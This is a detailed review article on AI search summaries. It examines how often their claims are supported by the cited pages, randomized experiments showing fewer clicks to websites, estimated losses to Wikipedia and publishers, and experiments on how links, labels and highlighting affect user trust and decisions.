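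The link right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the assistant. Another link in the answer supported a substantial share of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. The 53% figure is probably for Grok, which cited fewer than one page per answer on average in the donated conversations. For at least 15% to 20% of claims, the researchers found no supporting page.

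Many unsupported claims therefore do come from a source, but the summary links to the wrong page or to none. ChatGPT received about 43 search results per prompt and cited about four of them, so most of the pages it could draw on never appeared in its citations. If Google's model also reads more pages than Google shows, that would explain some of the "omitted" claims in AI Overviews.

#### Links added after the text

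If an engine looks for a page to cite only after the model has written a sentence, it may pick one that covers the same subject but doesn't contain the fact in the sentence. Vector similarity mostly measures topic, so a travel page that names Marley's museum but gives no exact opening date would closely match a sentence about when the museum opened.

Google doesn't mark which links, if any, it adds this way, so the evidence for this cause is indirect. This cause could explain misplaced links in ChatGPT or Claude, but a model that cites numbered passages as it writes can also attach the wrong number.

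#### Claims from training

Claims without any support in the search results are the most likely to have come from the model's memory. In ChatGPT's answers, they were also less accurate, averaging 2.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent link and 3.33 for claims supported only by an uncited page.

The gap probably understates how well missing support signals an error, because the scores are rough. The judge models' quality ratings for whole answers were within one point of the human rating only 67% to 77% of the time. Some claims in the lowest group may also have come from pages that the researchers could not download. Still, unsupported claims are more likely to be wrong. Oumi's data show a similar pattern, with sources supporting about 68% of the claims in correct summaries but only about half of those in wrong ones.

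#### Sources paraphrased too strongly

A summary sentence can also claim more than its source by dropping a condition or adding precision. The graders in the YouTube audit disagreed on how common this is. In summaries of web pages, such distortions seem less common than wholly added details, since most of the unsupported claims in AI Overviews were absent from the cited pages and the Stack Exchange test found few partial distortions.

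Some claims labeled as supported may still overstate their sources, because Xu and colleagues count a claim as supported if the page contains it in broader or less precise terms. Their example is the claim that the 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. One page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave only the show's usual length, so a reader would call the claim a guess. If all such "vague" claims counted as unsupported, the share of unsupported claims in AI Overviews would rise from 11.0% to 15.4%.

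## What users click when a summary appears

Readers have to open the pages a summary cites to check it, but Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a cited source on only about 1% of their visits to results pages with an AI Overview. Their data covers the 91,121 visits to Google that Pew's panel made in March 2025.

The panel also clicked ordinary links less often when a summary appeared, on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one. They ended their browsing session, defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds, after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

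A zero-click search is one in which the user opens no external website from the results page. These searches were already common on pages without a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that in about two thirds of all searches, with or without a summary, people either browsed elsewhere on Google or left without clicking a result.

### Why the Pew figures show only a correlation

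Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and many questions have a short answer. Someone who wants to know the year a film came out may not click anything, whether the year appears in a summary or in a snippet. If searches like this get summaries more often than other searches do, searches with summaries will get fewer clicks even if the summaries have no effect.

Chapekis and colleagues tried to adjust for each search's length and form and each person's habits with a statistical model. Searches with summaries still had fewer clicks, but the gap depended on the search. Based on the published coefficients, the odds of a click were about 46% lower with a summary for a three-word keyword search, but only about 24% lower for an eight-word question containing a noun and a verb. The second figure is imprecise, but the gap seems to be smallest for the kind of search that most often gets a summary.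 Two questions of the same length can still differ in how easily one sentence answers them, and the researchers do not claim that summaries cause fewer clicks.

Reloading the results pages in April added uncertainty, because Google may have added or dropped summaries since the original searches. The researchers also counted a click only if the next page a person visited was linked from the reloaded results page. Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. The complaint about the queries is weak, because they were typed by a panel recruited to represent the country.

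### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen avoided these problems by using a Chrome extension to randomly assign 1,065 American desktop users to three groups. The extension recorded each user's browsing for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. A control group of 396 people used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches.

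More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there was one. This matters because people who know an experiment is about clicking may click differently. Pages also loaded about equally fast in both groups.

Searches for which Google sent no summary provide a check on the design. The extension had nothing to remove, so the two groups saw the same kind of page and should have clicked equally often. A difference between them would have suggested that the people differed, or that the extension affected them in some way other than removing summaries.

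| April 2026 draft | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google sent a summary: external clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google sent a summary: searches with no external click | 72% | 54% |
| No summary (placebo): external clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| No summary (placebo): searches with no external click | 50% | 47% |

The small differences in the placebo rows could easily be chance. On searches with a summary, clicks were 38% lower when people could see the summary. The revised paper, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), reports a 39.8% fall in organic clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches, both very close to the April figures.

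Average clicks per search can fall because people open fewer pages or because more searches end without a click. Dividing the average by the share of searches with any click gives about 1.4 clicks in the control group and 1.3 in the group without summaries, so people who clicked at all opened about as many pages in either group. The loss of clicks comes almost entirely from searches where people clicked nothing.

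These counts include clicks on the sources that a summary cites, so the fall already accounts for those clicks. Agarwal and Sen attribute only about 8% of all clicks in their data to those citations. In Pew's panel, about one in nine clicks on pages with a summary went to cited sources.

On pages without a summary, half of the searches in the experiment led to an external website, while Pew's panel clicked a result 15% of the time. Pew probably missed many clicks because it had to match addresses against results collected weeks later, whereas the experiment's extension recorded clicks directly. The studies also differed in their participants and devices. The relative drops in clicks when a summary appeared were much closer, at 47% for Pew and about 40% for the experiment, which suggests that the summaries caused most of the drop Pew found.

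### Where the clicks disappear

Almost all of the drop in external clicks came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, people made 0.32 external clicks per search with the summary and 0.60 without it. When the summary was further down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it.

Moving a summary down the page might therefore preserve most of the clicks, but the experiment can't show this because Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower on searches where people already want a particular website. Testing it would require randomly assigning the summary's position.

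The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. With a summary at the top, clicks on the first organic result fell by nearly half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, estimated a loss of 34.5% for top-ranked pages in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Ahrefs's estimates come from comparing keywords, without random assignment, but the experiment's 48% drop falls between them.

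The June revision also divides searches by intent. Informational searches made up 71% of the total, and hiding the summary added 0.26 clicks per search. The effects on navigational and transactional searches were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. Summaries reduced clicks more among people above the median age of 37 and among those who said they were comfortable with AI tools.

The experiment found no change in clicks on advertisements, but these were rare in both groups, at about two per hundred searches with a summary, so it could have missed a modest effect. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found a 68% fall in the rate of clicks on ads for searches with summaries at 42 client organisations, but its figures compare different points in time, so they also reflect everything else that changed over more than a year. If the experiment is right, Google keeps its advertising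 income from these searches while the websites listed below the summary lose visitors.

### The effect on all searches

The 38% applies only to searches that get a summary. To find the effect on Google's total organic clicks, the unaffected searches have to be included. In this sample, 42% of searches had a summary and the others brought 0.63 clicks each:

with summaries: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525 clicks per search

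without summaries: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622 clicks per search

The fall is 1 − 0.525/0.622, or about 16%.

Agarwal and Sen's own average over all searches was 0.64 without summaries and 0.52 with them, a fall of 19%. These figures include the chance difference on the placebo searches, which the calculation above leaves out. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw summaries made about 51 external clicks each, compared with about 60 for the others, or roughly 15% fewer. An overall loss of 15% to 19% is therefore a fair estimate for desktop searches in early 2026.

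The figure would be higher if Google showed summaries more often. Aral and colleagues found summaries on 67% of the searches in their set, which were mostly questions. At that rate, the same calculation gives 25%, assuming that summaries reduced clicks just as much on the additional searches.

If summaries made people search more, Google could send out as many visitors as before, even with fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in how often the two groups searched, but this result is much less precise than the one on clicks. The control group averaged 98 searches, and the published margin of error ranges from about 12 fewer searches because of the summaries to about 22 more. Total clicks per person are better evidence because they include clicks from any additional searches, and they still fell.

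#### Phones and newer designs

The experiment covered only desktop computers. A usability study reported in The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* found that summaries cut clicks to external sites by about two thirds on desktops and by nearly half on phones. People clicked links inside the summary 7.4% of the time on desktops and 19% on phones. If these results hold more widely, the loss of clicks may be somewhat smaller on phones.

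The results page has also changed since the experiment. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells search-marketing software, describes a test that began in late August, in which some summaries open already expanded. This pushes the links further down. The effect on clicks seems to depend on how prominent the summary is, so the loss on those pages could be larger than in January.

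However, AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* cites Semrush data showing that the share of zero-click searches among keywords with AI Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. AdExchanger suggests that users may be clicking more as they get used to the new page. A change in the mix of searches could also explain the drop. Google showed summaries on more than twice as many of Semrush's keywords in November as in January. If the new ones included more searches for brands or shops, the zero-click share would fall even if users' habits stayed the same.

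### Google's case for better clicks

Google disputes that its AI features harm websites. In August 2025 Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote that total organic clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back to Google (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). She argued that people who only want the date of the next full moon may stop at the summary, while those who want to go deeper still click, and that their visits are more valuable.

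Reid gave no numbers, so outsiders can't check the claim about totals. The claim is also compatible with the experiment, because Reid compared two years, while the experiment compared searching with and without summaries at the same time. If Google had nearly a fifth more searches than a year earlier, a 16% loss of clicks per search would leave total clicks unchanged, but websites would still have received more visits without the summaries.

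The claim about quality is easier to test. Agarwal and Sen's revision measured how often people used the back button to return to the results after a click, how long they stayed, and how often they "bounced", meaning they left within ten seconds without doing anything else on the page. None of the three measures differed meaningfully between the groups.

This is strong evidence against Reid's argument because a summary would have prevented about 40% of the clicks in the group without summaries. If 20% of ordinary visits and 40% of the prevented ones bounced, that group would have had a bounce rate of about 28%, compared with 20% in the group with summaries. An 8-point gap would be hard to miss in a sample of tens of thousands of searches. Summaries therefore seem to remove useful visits about as often as useless ones.

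Reid has also argued that visitors who come through AI Overviews are more ready to buy, and the experiment didn't measure sales or publishers' revenue. Time spent on a page is also a rough measure, because it can include time when the page is open but no one is reading it.

Website owners have only recently had their own figures to compare. In December 2026, Southern's *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* reported a check of ten sites. The click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times a link was shown) for AI Overviews and AI Mode combined was less than half the rate for ordinary web search. Ten sites are too few for a general estimate. The result also doesn't show how many clicks sites lost to the summaries, because a link in a summary can appear in addition to the site's ordinary listing.

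One website tested how many of its clicks came from Google's AI features by opting out of them. The estimate was 21%, but the site's regular listings may have gained some clicks afterwards, in which case its real loss was smaller (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*).

### No measurable gain in satisfaction

Agarwal and Sen found no sign in users' ratings that summaries made searching better, which could have justified the loss of visits. At the end of the two weeks, they asked participants to rate Google Search from 1 to 5. The group that lost summaries on two fifths of its searches and the group that kept them both gave it about 4 for overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The estimates were precise enough to rule out anything but a small difference.

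The questions could detect some differences, because the group sent to AI Mode gave much lower scores. But they asked about Google in general, and people may rate a service they have used for years mostly out of habit. The survey also doesn't show whether summaries saved time or led to more correct answers. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, takes the results to mean that AI Overviews "give users nothing", but the survey shows only that most people don't miss the summaries, at least for two weeks.

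### When AI Mode replaces the list

Clicks fell further in the AI Mode group, where Agarwal and Sen counted 0.36 external clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group and 0.64 for people without summaries. About 70% of AI Mode searches ended without an external click. Satisfaction and perceived quality fell to about 2.9 out of 5, and ease of finding information fell to 3.2.

These figures are less reliable than the others because many more people dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed another one that adds a code to the search address to bring back a plain list of links. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in them. Those who wanted links were probably the most likely to leave, so the remaining group would click less than average and the fall in clicks would be exaggerated. The survey probably overstates satisfaction with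 AI Mode, because the people who disliked it most had already left.

The real gap in clicks per question between AI Mode and ordinary results pages may be larger than the published one, because a question and all its follow-ups in AI Mode counted as one search. A long conversation with two clicks therefore averaged two clicks per search. On an ordinary results page, the same questions and clicks would have been spread over several searches, giving a lower average.

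A second randomised experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, tested 1,100 people who used Google in their everyday browsing. Lazuk (2026) summarises it in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an external website by 8.8 percentage points, close to the 10-point rise over all searches in Agarwal and Sen's data. Two independent experiments found similar effects, so the main result is unlikely to be an accident of one sample or one piece of software.

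Using only AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points. Dobler (2026) gives the period as one week in *Studie*, a German report on the trial. News sites, Reddit and Wikipedia all lost clicks. People had fewer but longer search sessions, and the share who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 points. They were less satisfied and trusted the information less, and some complained that it was hard to reach a particular website. In September, Montti (2026) summarized what is very probably the same trial in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, writing that Google sends fewer clicks and people dislike it.

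Both experiments forced people to use AI Mode for every search, including searches for a bank's login page, where a written answer mostly gets in the way. The lower ratings are a better guide to what would happen if Google made AI Mode the default for everything than to the experience of people who choose it for complicated questions.

Whether people click also depends on what they are looking for. In a usability study of AI Mode by the newsletter Growth Memo, 77.6% of sessions involved no visit to an external website, and the few clicks were mostly for transactions. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries* reports on a test in which most people visited websites when they had to choose services such as a doctor or dentist. Someone booking an appointment has to reach the dentist, but a summary may be enough for someone who wants to know what a skin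 condition looks like. A dental practice could therefore keep most of its visitors while a medical information site loses many.

### Visits to Wikipedia

The experiments show what individuals do, but not how many visits a particular website has lost. Wikipedia is the best place to measure that because it publishes its traffic for every article. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles. Americans got AI Overviews in May 2024, well before Germans did. If English search traffic then fell more than German and French traffic, the summaries are a likely cause.

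The method, difference-in-differences, measures how search visits to each edition changed after May 2024 and subtracts one change from the other. This cancels out anything that affected both editions, such as a quiet summer. The October 2026 version of the paper covers about 500,000 articles for each comparison. Visits from search engines to English Wikipedia fell by 5.45% compared with the German edition and by 4.82% compared with the French. The two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

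Their first version, from February 2026, put the loss at about 15%. It counted page views from all sources and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Most importantly, it compared the number of views lost, not the percentage. English articles get many times more views, so an equal percentage fall in every edition would have looked like an extra loss for English. In that data, views fell by about 17% for the English articles and about 14% for the other four editions together, a gap of under 4%, which is close to the newer estimates.

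The estimate still depends on which language edition is used for comparison. Search traffic to English articles fell by 16.5% relative to Japanese ones, though Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this less weight because the readers differ more and the period is shorter. They also tested how much the editions could have diverged for other reasons before the result was no longer clear. The margin was not wide, at 40% of the largest shift in the months before the rollout for German and 35% for French.

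ChatGPT could have caused such a drift if English speakers turned to it sooner than German and French speakers did. A study reported in PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT search access cuts traditional search* found that traditional search fell by 9.4% when more people gained access to ChatGPT's search function. The Wikipedia result is therefore probably in the right direction, but it is less certain than the experimental results.

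A 5% loss is consistent with the 40% drop in clicks from the experiment, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google showed summaries on only some searches in 2024. If, for example, 40% of the visits came from Americans and 30% of their searches had a summary that cut clicks by 40%, the total loss would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.8%. The 5% also leaves out later page views. People who arrive from Google often follow links to other articles, and those views are lost along with the first visit.

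### Publishers

Publishers report much larger losses than 5% or 16%. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites figures from the data company Similarweb showing that visits to CNN's website fell by about 30% in a year, and visits to Business Insider and HuffPost by about 40%. UCLA Anderson Review adds that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff, and that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 because of the "decimation of search traffic". It also reports that the travel blog The Planet D lost half its visitors in 2024, shortly after AI Overviews launched.

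Summaries can't explain all of these losses. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and AI Overviews weren't available to ordinary users for the first two of those three years. Summaries are also rare on searches for current news. Even if a site got all its visitors from Google, an average loss of 16% would be only about half of CNN's fall. Changes in Google's ranking, chatbot use and a general loss of interest in news could all contribute.

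The average also doesn't show which sites lose most. A travel blog that relies on searches such as "what to see in Lisbon in two days" may have a summary above nearly all of them. In the experiment, the top results lost almost half their clicks when a summary appeared, so such a blog could plausibly lose half its visitors. A news site that people open directly would lose much less.

Visits from AI chatbots don't replace those lost from search. ChatGPT sent out 1.2 billion visits between September and November 2025, 52% more than a year earlier, according to AdExchanger. Yet *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, a summary of data from the analytics company Chartbeat, reports that AI chatbots account for less than 1% of publishers' page views from referrals. It also reports that referrals from Google Search fell 34% in a year, while total visits to publishers fell only 6%, so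 the effect on a site depends heavily on its other sources of readers.

In September 2025, before the experimental evidence was available, the judge in the US government's monopoly case against Google decided not to make the company offer publishers an opt-out from its AI products. Radsch writes that the judge declined because no publisher had testified. Agarwal and Sen say that their results don't establish a breach of competition law.

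### Less to summarise

Summaries depend on pages that other people write. If fewer readers visit those pages, the writers earn less from advertising and subscriptions, some stop writing, and the search engine has fewer good pages to summarise. The summaries could then get worse even if the models improve.

Researchers have shown only the first step, the loss of visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that if Wikipedia carried advertising, its lost visits would cost it between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month. Wikipedia has no advertising, but its volunteers may react to a smaller audience, since earlier research found that reach affects how much people contribute. The paper describes the whole loop but doesn't estimate whether people have written less because of AI Overviews. Business Insider's job cuts show that lost traffic can shrink a newsroom, though not how much of the loss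 came from summaries.

The damage would probably be uneven. Hospitals, universities, government agencies and shops publish pages for reasons other than advertising and would mostly continue. Independent reviewers, specialist blogs and local newspapers depend more on visits, and their pages are often the only source for what they cover. Agarwal and Sen also raise the possibility that good publishers will withhold their content from AI systems, making the answers worse. Paying publishers for their content could replace some of the lost advertising income, but it wouldn't bring them new subscribers, because readers who never visit a site rarely subscribe to it.

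## How users judge what a summary tells them

Chapekis and colleagues found that people seldom click the sources a summary cites, so nearly all readers have to judge the summary by what the results page shows.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* that people using a list of links can see whether several sources agree and consider who published them. An AI summary merges the sources into one text, and its links are often no bigger than footnotes. Readers are left to judge it by its fluency, its place at the top of the page, the search engine's reputation and the presence of links.

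A false summary can have all of these. Aral and colleagues describe one in which Google claimed that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. A reader would have had to open the study behind the claim to see that it had found the higher risk in women who had decided against an abortion.

### The same text with and without an AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how page features affect trust when the text stays the same. In January 2024 they collected the answers to nine queries from Google's generative search, then an opt-in trial. Five were policy questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, and four were ordinary searches, such as "how often do adults need vaccines". That March and April, 4,927 American adults read all nine answers in random order.

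The researchers randomly divided the participants into six groups of about 800. One group was told that generative AI had written the answers, which appeared without links. Another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI version with one addition: links to sources, coloured highlighting of well-supported and doubtful statements, a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how Google's system works.

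After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score. They also asked participants whether they would share the answer with a friend.

The table compares each group with the one that saw the plain AI version. To calculate the p-values, Li and Aral reshuffled the participants between groups 500 times. Each p-value is the share of reshuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

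| What the group saw | Change in trust | p | Change in willingness to share | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as ordinary search | +0.043 | 0.27 | +0.141 | 0.02 |
| AI answer with links | +0.091 | 0.03 | +0.121 | 0.04 |
| AI answer with coloured highlighting | −0.157 | under 0.01 | −0.179 | under 0.01 |
| AI answer with a helpfulness figure | +0.018 | 0.64 | +0.022 | 0.68 |
| AI answer with an explanation | −0.011 | 0.77 | +0.011 | 0.85 |

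Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the gap of 0.043 points hardly supports this. It is significant in an ordinary test only because the test treats all 44,343 ratings as if they came from different people, although each participant gave nine. In the reshuffling check, a gap that size appeared more than a quarter of the time. There is stronger evidence that people are reluctant to share an answer labelled as AI. Neither result compares a summary with a list of links, because the "ordinary search" group also read a single written answer.

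#### Links, valid and invalid

Links raised trust by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings vary). This small effect did not depend on the quality of the links.

Two of Google's nine answers were partly wrong. The one on how often adults need vaccines recommended a booster for a much narrower age range than the article it cited. The one on "government policy to fight inflation" included higher government spending and tax cuts, which fight deflation, and cited an article on fighting deflation. Li and Aral left both answers unchanged. Links significantly raised trust for only three queries, including the one on inflation.

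For the other seven queries, the researchers deliberately made some links faulty. Each participant in the group with links saw a faulty link in three of these seven answers. For five queries the faulty link was broken, and for two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.021 points lower when an answer had a faulty link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, a faulty link might have lowered trust by about 0.05 points at most, roughly half as much as links raised it.

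This is a mild test, since the researchers replaced only one link in each answer. Readers didn't notice the fault, and they could have found it only by clicking. Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each page. But those who met a faulty link in the first answer, when people were paying the most attention, trusted the answers no less than the others did.

#### Helpfulness figures and explanations

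The helpfulness figure seems to have had no effect in the table because the table combines two opposite versions of it. The researchers made up the share of users who had found the information helpful, using 65% to 95% in some answers and 5% to 35% in others. Trust was 0.213 points higher with the high figures than with the low ones, more than twice the effect of source links.

The explanation came from Google's description of its system. It included the claim that high-quality web results help reduce hallucinations, along with limitations such as misinterpretation and bias. On average it made no difference, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it, so an explanation that includes warnings can still reassure beginners.

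#### Which groups were more affected

College graduates, technology workers, frequent users of generative AI and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than others did. Links had a larger effect on people without a degree, people outside technology and Democrats. Li and Aral think less educated people are more vulnerable to what they call a "veneer of rigor".

These differences are less certain than the averages. About a third of the participants had no degree, so the effect of links on them comes from comparing two groups of roughly 270 people. The effect in the whole sample was only just distinguishable from chance, and chance differences are larger in smaller groups.

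Li and Aral also report that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, perhaps because they judged it less critically. Each additional point of trust went with about one second less on a page where people typically spent most of a minute. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in reading time, too little to support that interpretation.

### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 participants each ask a website ten questions of their own in March 2024. The website passed the questions to ChatGPT and returned answers of up to three sentences. Depending on their group, participants got answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared only as numbers unless participants hovered over them to see the web address. Some participants got citations to relevant pages, which the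 website found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this less clearly than their abstract suggests. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, they found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. They didn't test this difference directly, and with 87 people in the group that got random citations, it could easily be chance.

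The 0.27-point penalty is puzzling. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and without checking, they could not have known whether the pages were relevant. To lower the average by 0.27 points, the checked answers would have had to be rated almost three points lower. But answers whose random citations had been checked averaged 7.55, only about half a point below the usual rating for answers with citations. Most of the penalty is probably a chance difference between the people in the two groups, since each person gave ten ratings and the analysis treated them as independent. If so, random citations work nearly as well as relevant ones, as Li and Aral's results also suggest.

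People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because looking at the addresses made them doubtful, or because they were already doubtful and looked for that reason. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, which follows from a philosophical account of trust as not feeling the need to monitor someone. They can't tell from their data which is right, because participants rated each answer only once. But seeing a random address did not lower people's ratings of the next few answers, which is hard to explain if the address had lowered their trust.

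In this experiment, checking a citation only meant looking at its address, not reading the page. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people checked at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. More citations therefore led more people to check, even though they didn't raise trust any further.

### Position and one-sided summaries

A summary can change what people think about a subject even if they don't especially trust the summary. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Everyone who was shown a given topic saw the same twelve results. Four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results by GPT-4o, which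 had been told to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

The summaries shifted people's attitudes. On a six-point scale from bad to good, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable after a summary of benefits than without a summary, and 0.40 points less favourable after a summary of harms. Both effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries contained only information already on the page, and people spent about as long on pages with a summary as on pages without one.

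The effect on people's consumption plans and policy views was narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. Summaries of harms made people less likely to say they would consume the product and changed their support for restrictions, while summaries of benefits had no statistically significant effect on either. Warnings may be more persuasive than praise, and participants also rated the summaries of harms as more useful.

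A summary at the top changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, by 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though the difference for benefits could be due to chance. Position had no effect on how much people said they trusted the summary, so asking only about trust would not have revealed that position affected attitudes.

The experiment didn't compare the AI summaries with a paragraph written by a person, so it doesn't show that AI is especially persuasive. Any prominent text that repeated only the results on one side might have had the same effect. The summaries were also one-sided by design, and participants couldn't click anything. Real AI Overviews can still lean clearly to one side. Grossman and colleagues found that a third of those on debate questions opened with a plain yes or no. In the experiment, people who knew little about the subject moved the most after a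 summary of benefits, and people often search for subjects they don't know much about.

### From trust to correct decisions

Ratings of trust don't show whether people end up with the right answer. Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft tested this with a task that had a correct answer. They asked 90 Americans to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business, five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

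Participants used either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which apparently answered from the model's training without fetching any pages. For the last choice, the researchers picked a vehicle that they knew the model got wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task asked for its cargo space with the back seats folded, but the model tended to give the figure with the seats up.

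| | Search engine | Language model tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the choice that misled the model | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People using the language model were twice as fast as people using the search engine and just as accurate as long as the model was right. When it was wrong, about half of them also answered incorrectly. They rated their results as no less reliable than search engine users rated theirs, so those who had received the wrong figure evidently hadn't noticed.

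Records of the last choice show that people followed the tool closely. Of the 51 people who used it, 30 asked a single question. The tool gave 23 of them the wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong vehicle, while the other seven got the right answer and chose correctly. Eleven people asked four or more questions, and all chose the right vehicle, but only because none of their questions had brought up the error. No one who saw a wrong figure asked about it again, even though the cargo space the tool gave was strangely small for such a large vehicle.

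Whether the tool helps or harms overall depends on how often it is wrong. Going by the averages in the table, its users would make more mistakes than search engine users if more than about 6% of the choices were misleading. That threshold is very rough, because the tool's 3-point advantage on routine choices could be due to chance. If it is, any misleading choices would leave the tool's users less accurate than search engine users.

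The four correct answers that came first may have taught people to rely on the tool. That doesn't make the result less realistic, because people who use AI Overviews every day also see mostly correct answers. Participants got $4 whatever they chose, which probably did matter, since someone about to spend thousands of dollars on a car has more reason to check. An engine that fetches web pages would also be less likely to make this mistake.

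### Marking the doubtful parts

A second experiment tested whether a visible warning would make people check the answers. Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a similar tool, built on the older GPT-3 because it provides the probability of each piece of text it generates. One group saw plain answers. Another saw numbers highlighted in green if their probability was above 50% and in red otherwise. The last group saw only the red highlights.

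All the groups did well when the answers were right. On the choice where the tool's first answer was usually wrong, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The improvement came mostly from people who saw a red number and asked another question.

Colours lowered trust and willingness to share in Li and Aral's highlighting experiment, but this does not necessarily conflict with the result from Spatharioti and colleagues. An orange mark in this experiment meant that Google had found content that differed from the statement, or nothing relevant. The researchers placed these marks by hand on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so it was sensible to trust those claims less. Spatharioti and colleagues measured whether people reached the right decision, and people did so by trusting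 a wrong number less.

Li and Aral's experiment can't establish their claim that highlighting reduced trust whether the marked confidence was high or low, because no group saw only green marks. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.338 points lower with only orange. If the two versions were about equally common, the average effect of −0.157 implies that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and that both colours together barely changed it. Reliability ratings in the Microsoft experiment followed a similar pattern, averaging 4.1 for plain answers, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red only, although these gaps could be due to chance. Marking the well-supported parts of an answer may therefore offset the loss of trust that warnings cause.

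Aral and colleagues recommend that search companies highlight doubtful claims, on the grounds that this reduces over-reliance without a loss of speed. Spatharioti and colleagues, however, report that the follow-up questions took some extra time. The extra time seems worthwhile because the share of right answers more than doubled, but a search company that competes on speed might disagree.

The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in a real search engine. The researchers gave the tool correct measurements from the second question onwards, so participants who checked always got the right numbers. In ordinary use, asking again may bring back the same mistake. In the study, the model also assigned low probabilities to the wrong numbers, but a model can assign a high probability to a false statement, especially if the page it draws on contains the same error. A green mark on such a statement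 would make users more likely to believe it. Even with the red marks, more than 40% of the participants chose the wrong vehicle.

### Questions that lean one way

The experiments described so far fixed the question or the answer, but in a conversation with a search engine, people choose what to ask next. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) studied whether this narrows what people look for. Selective exposure is psychologists' term for preferring information that fits one's existing views.

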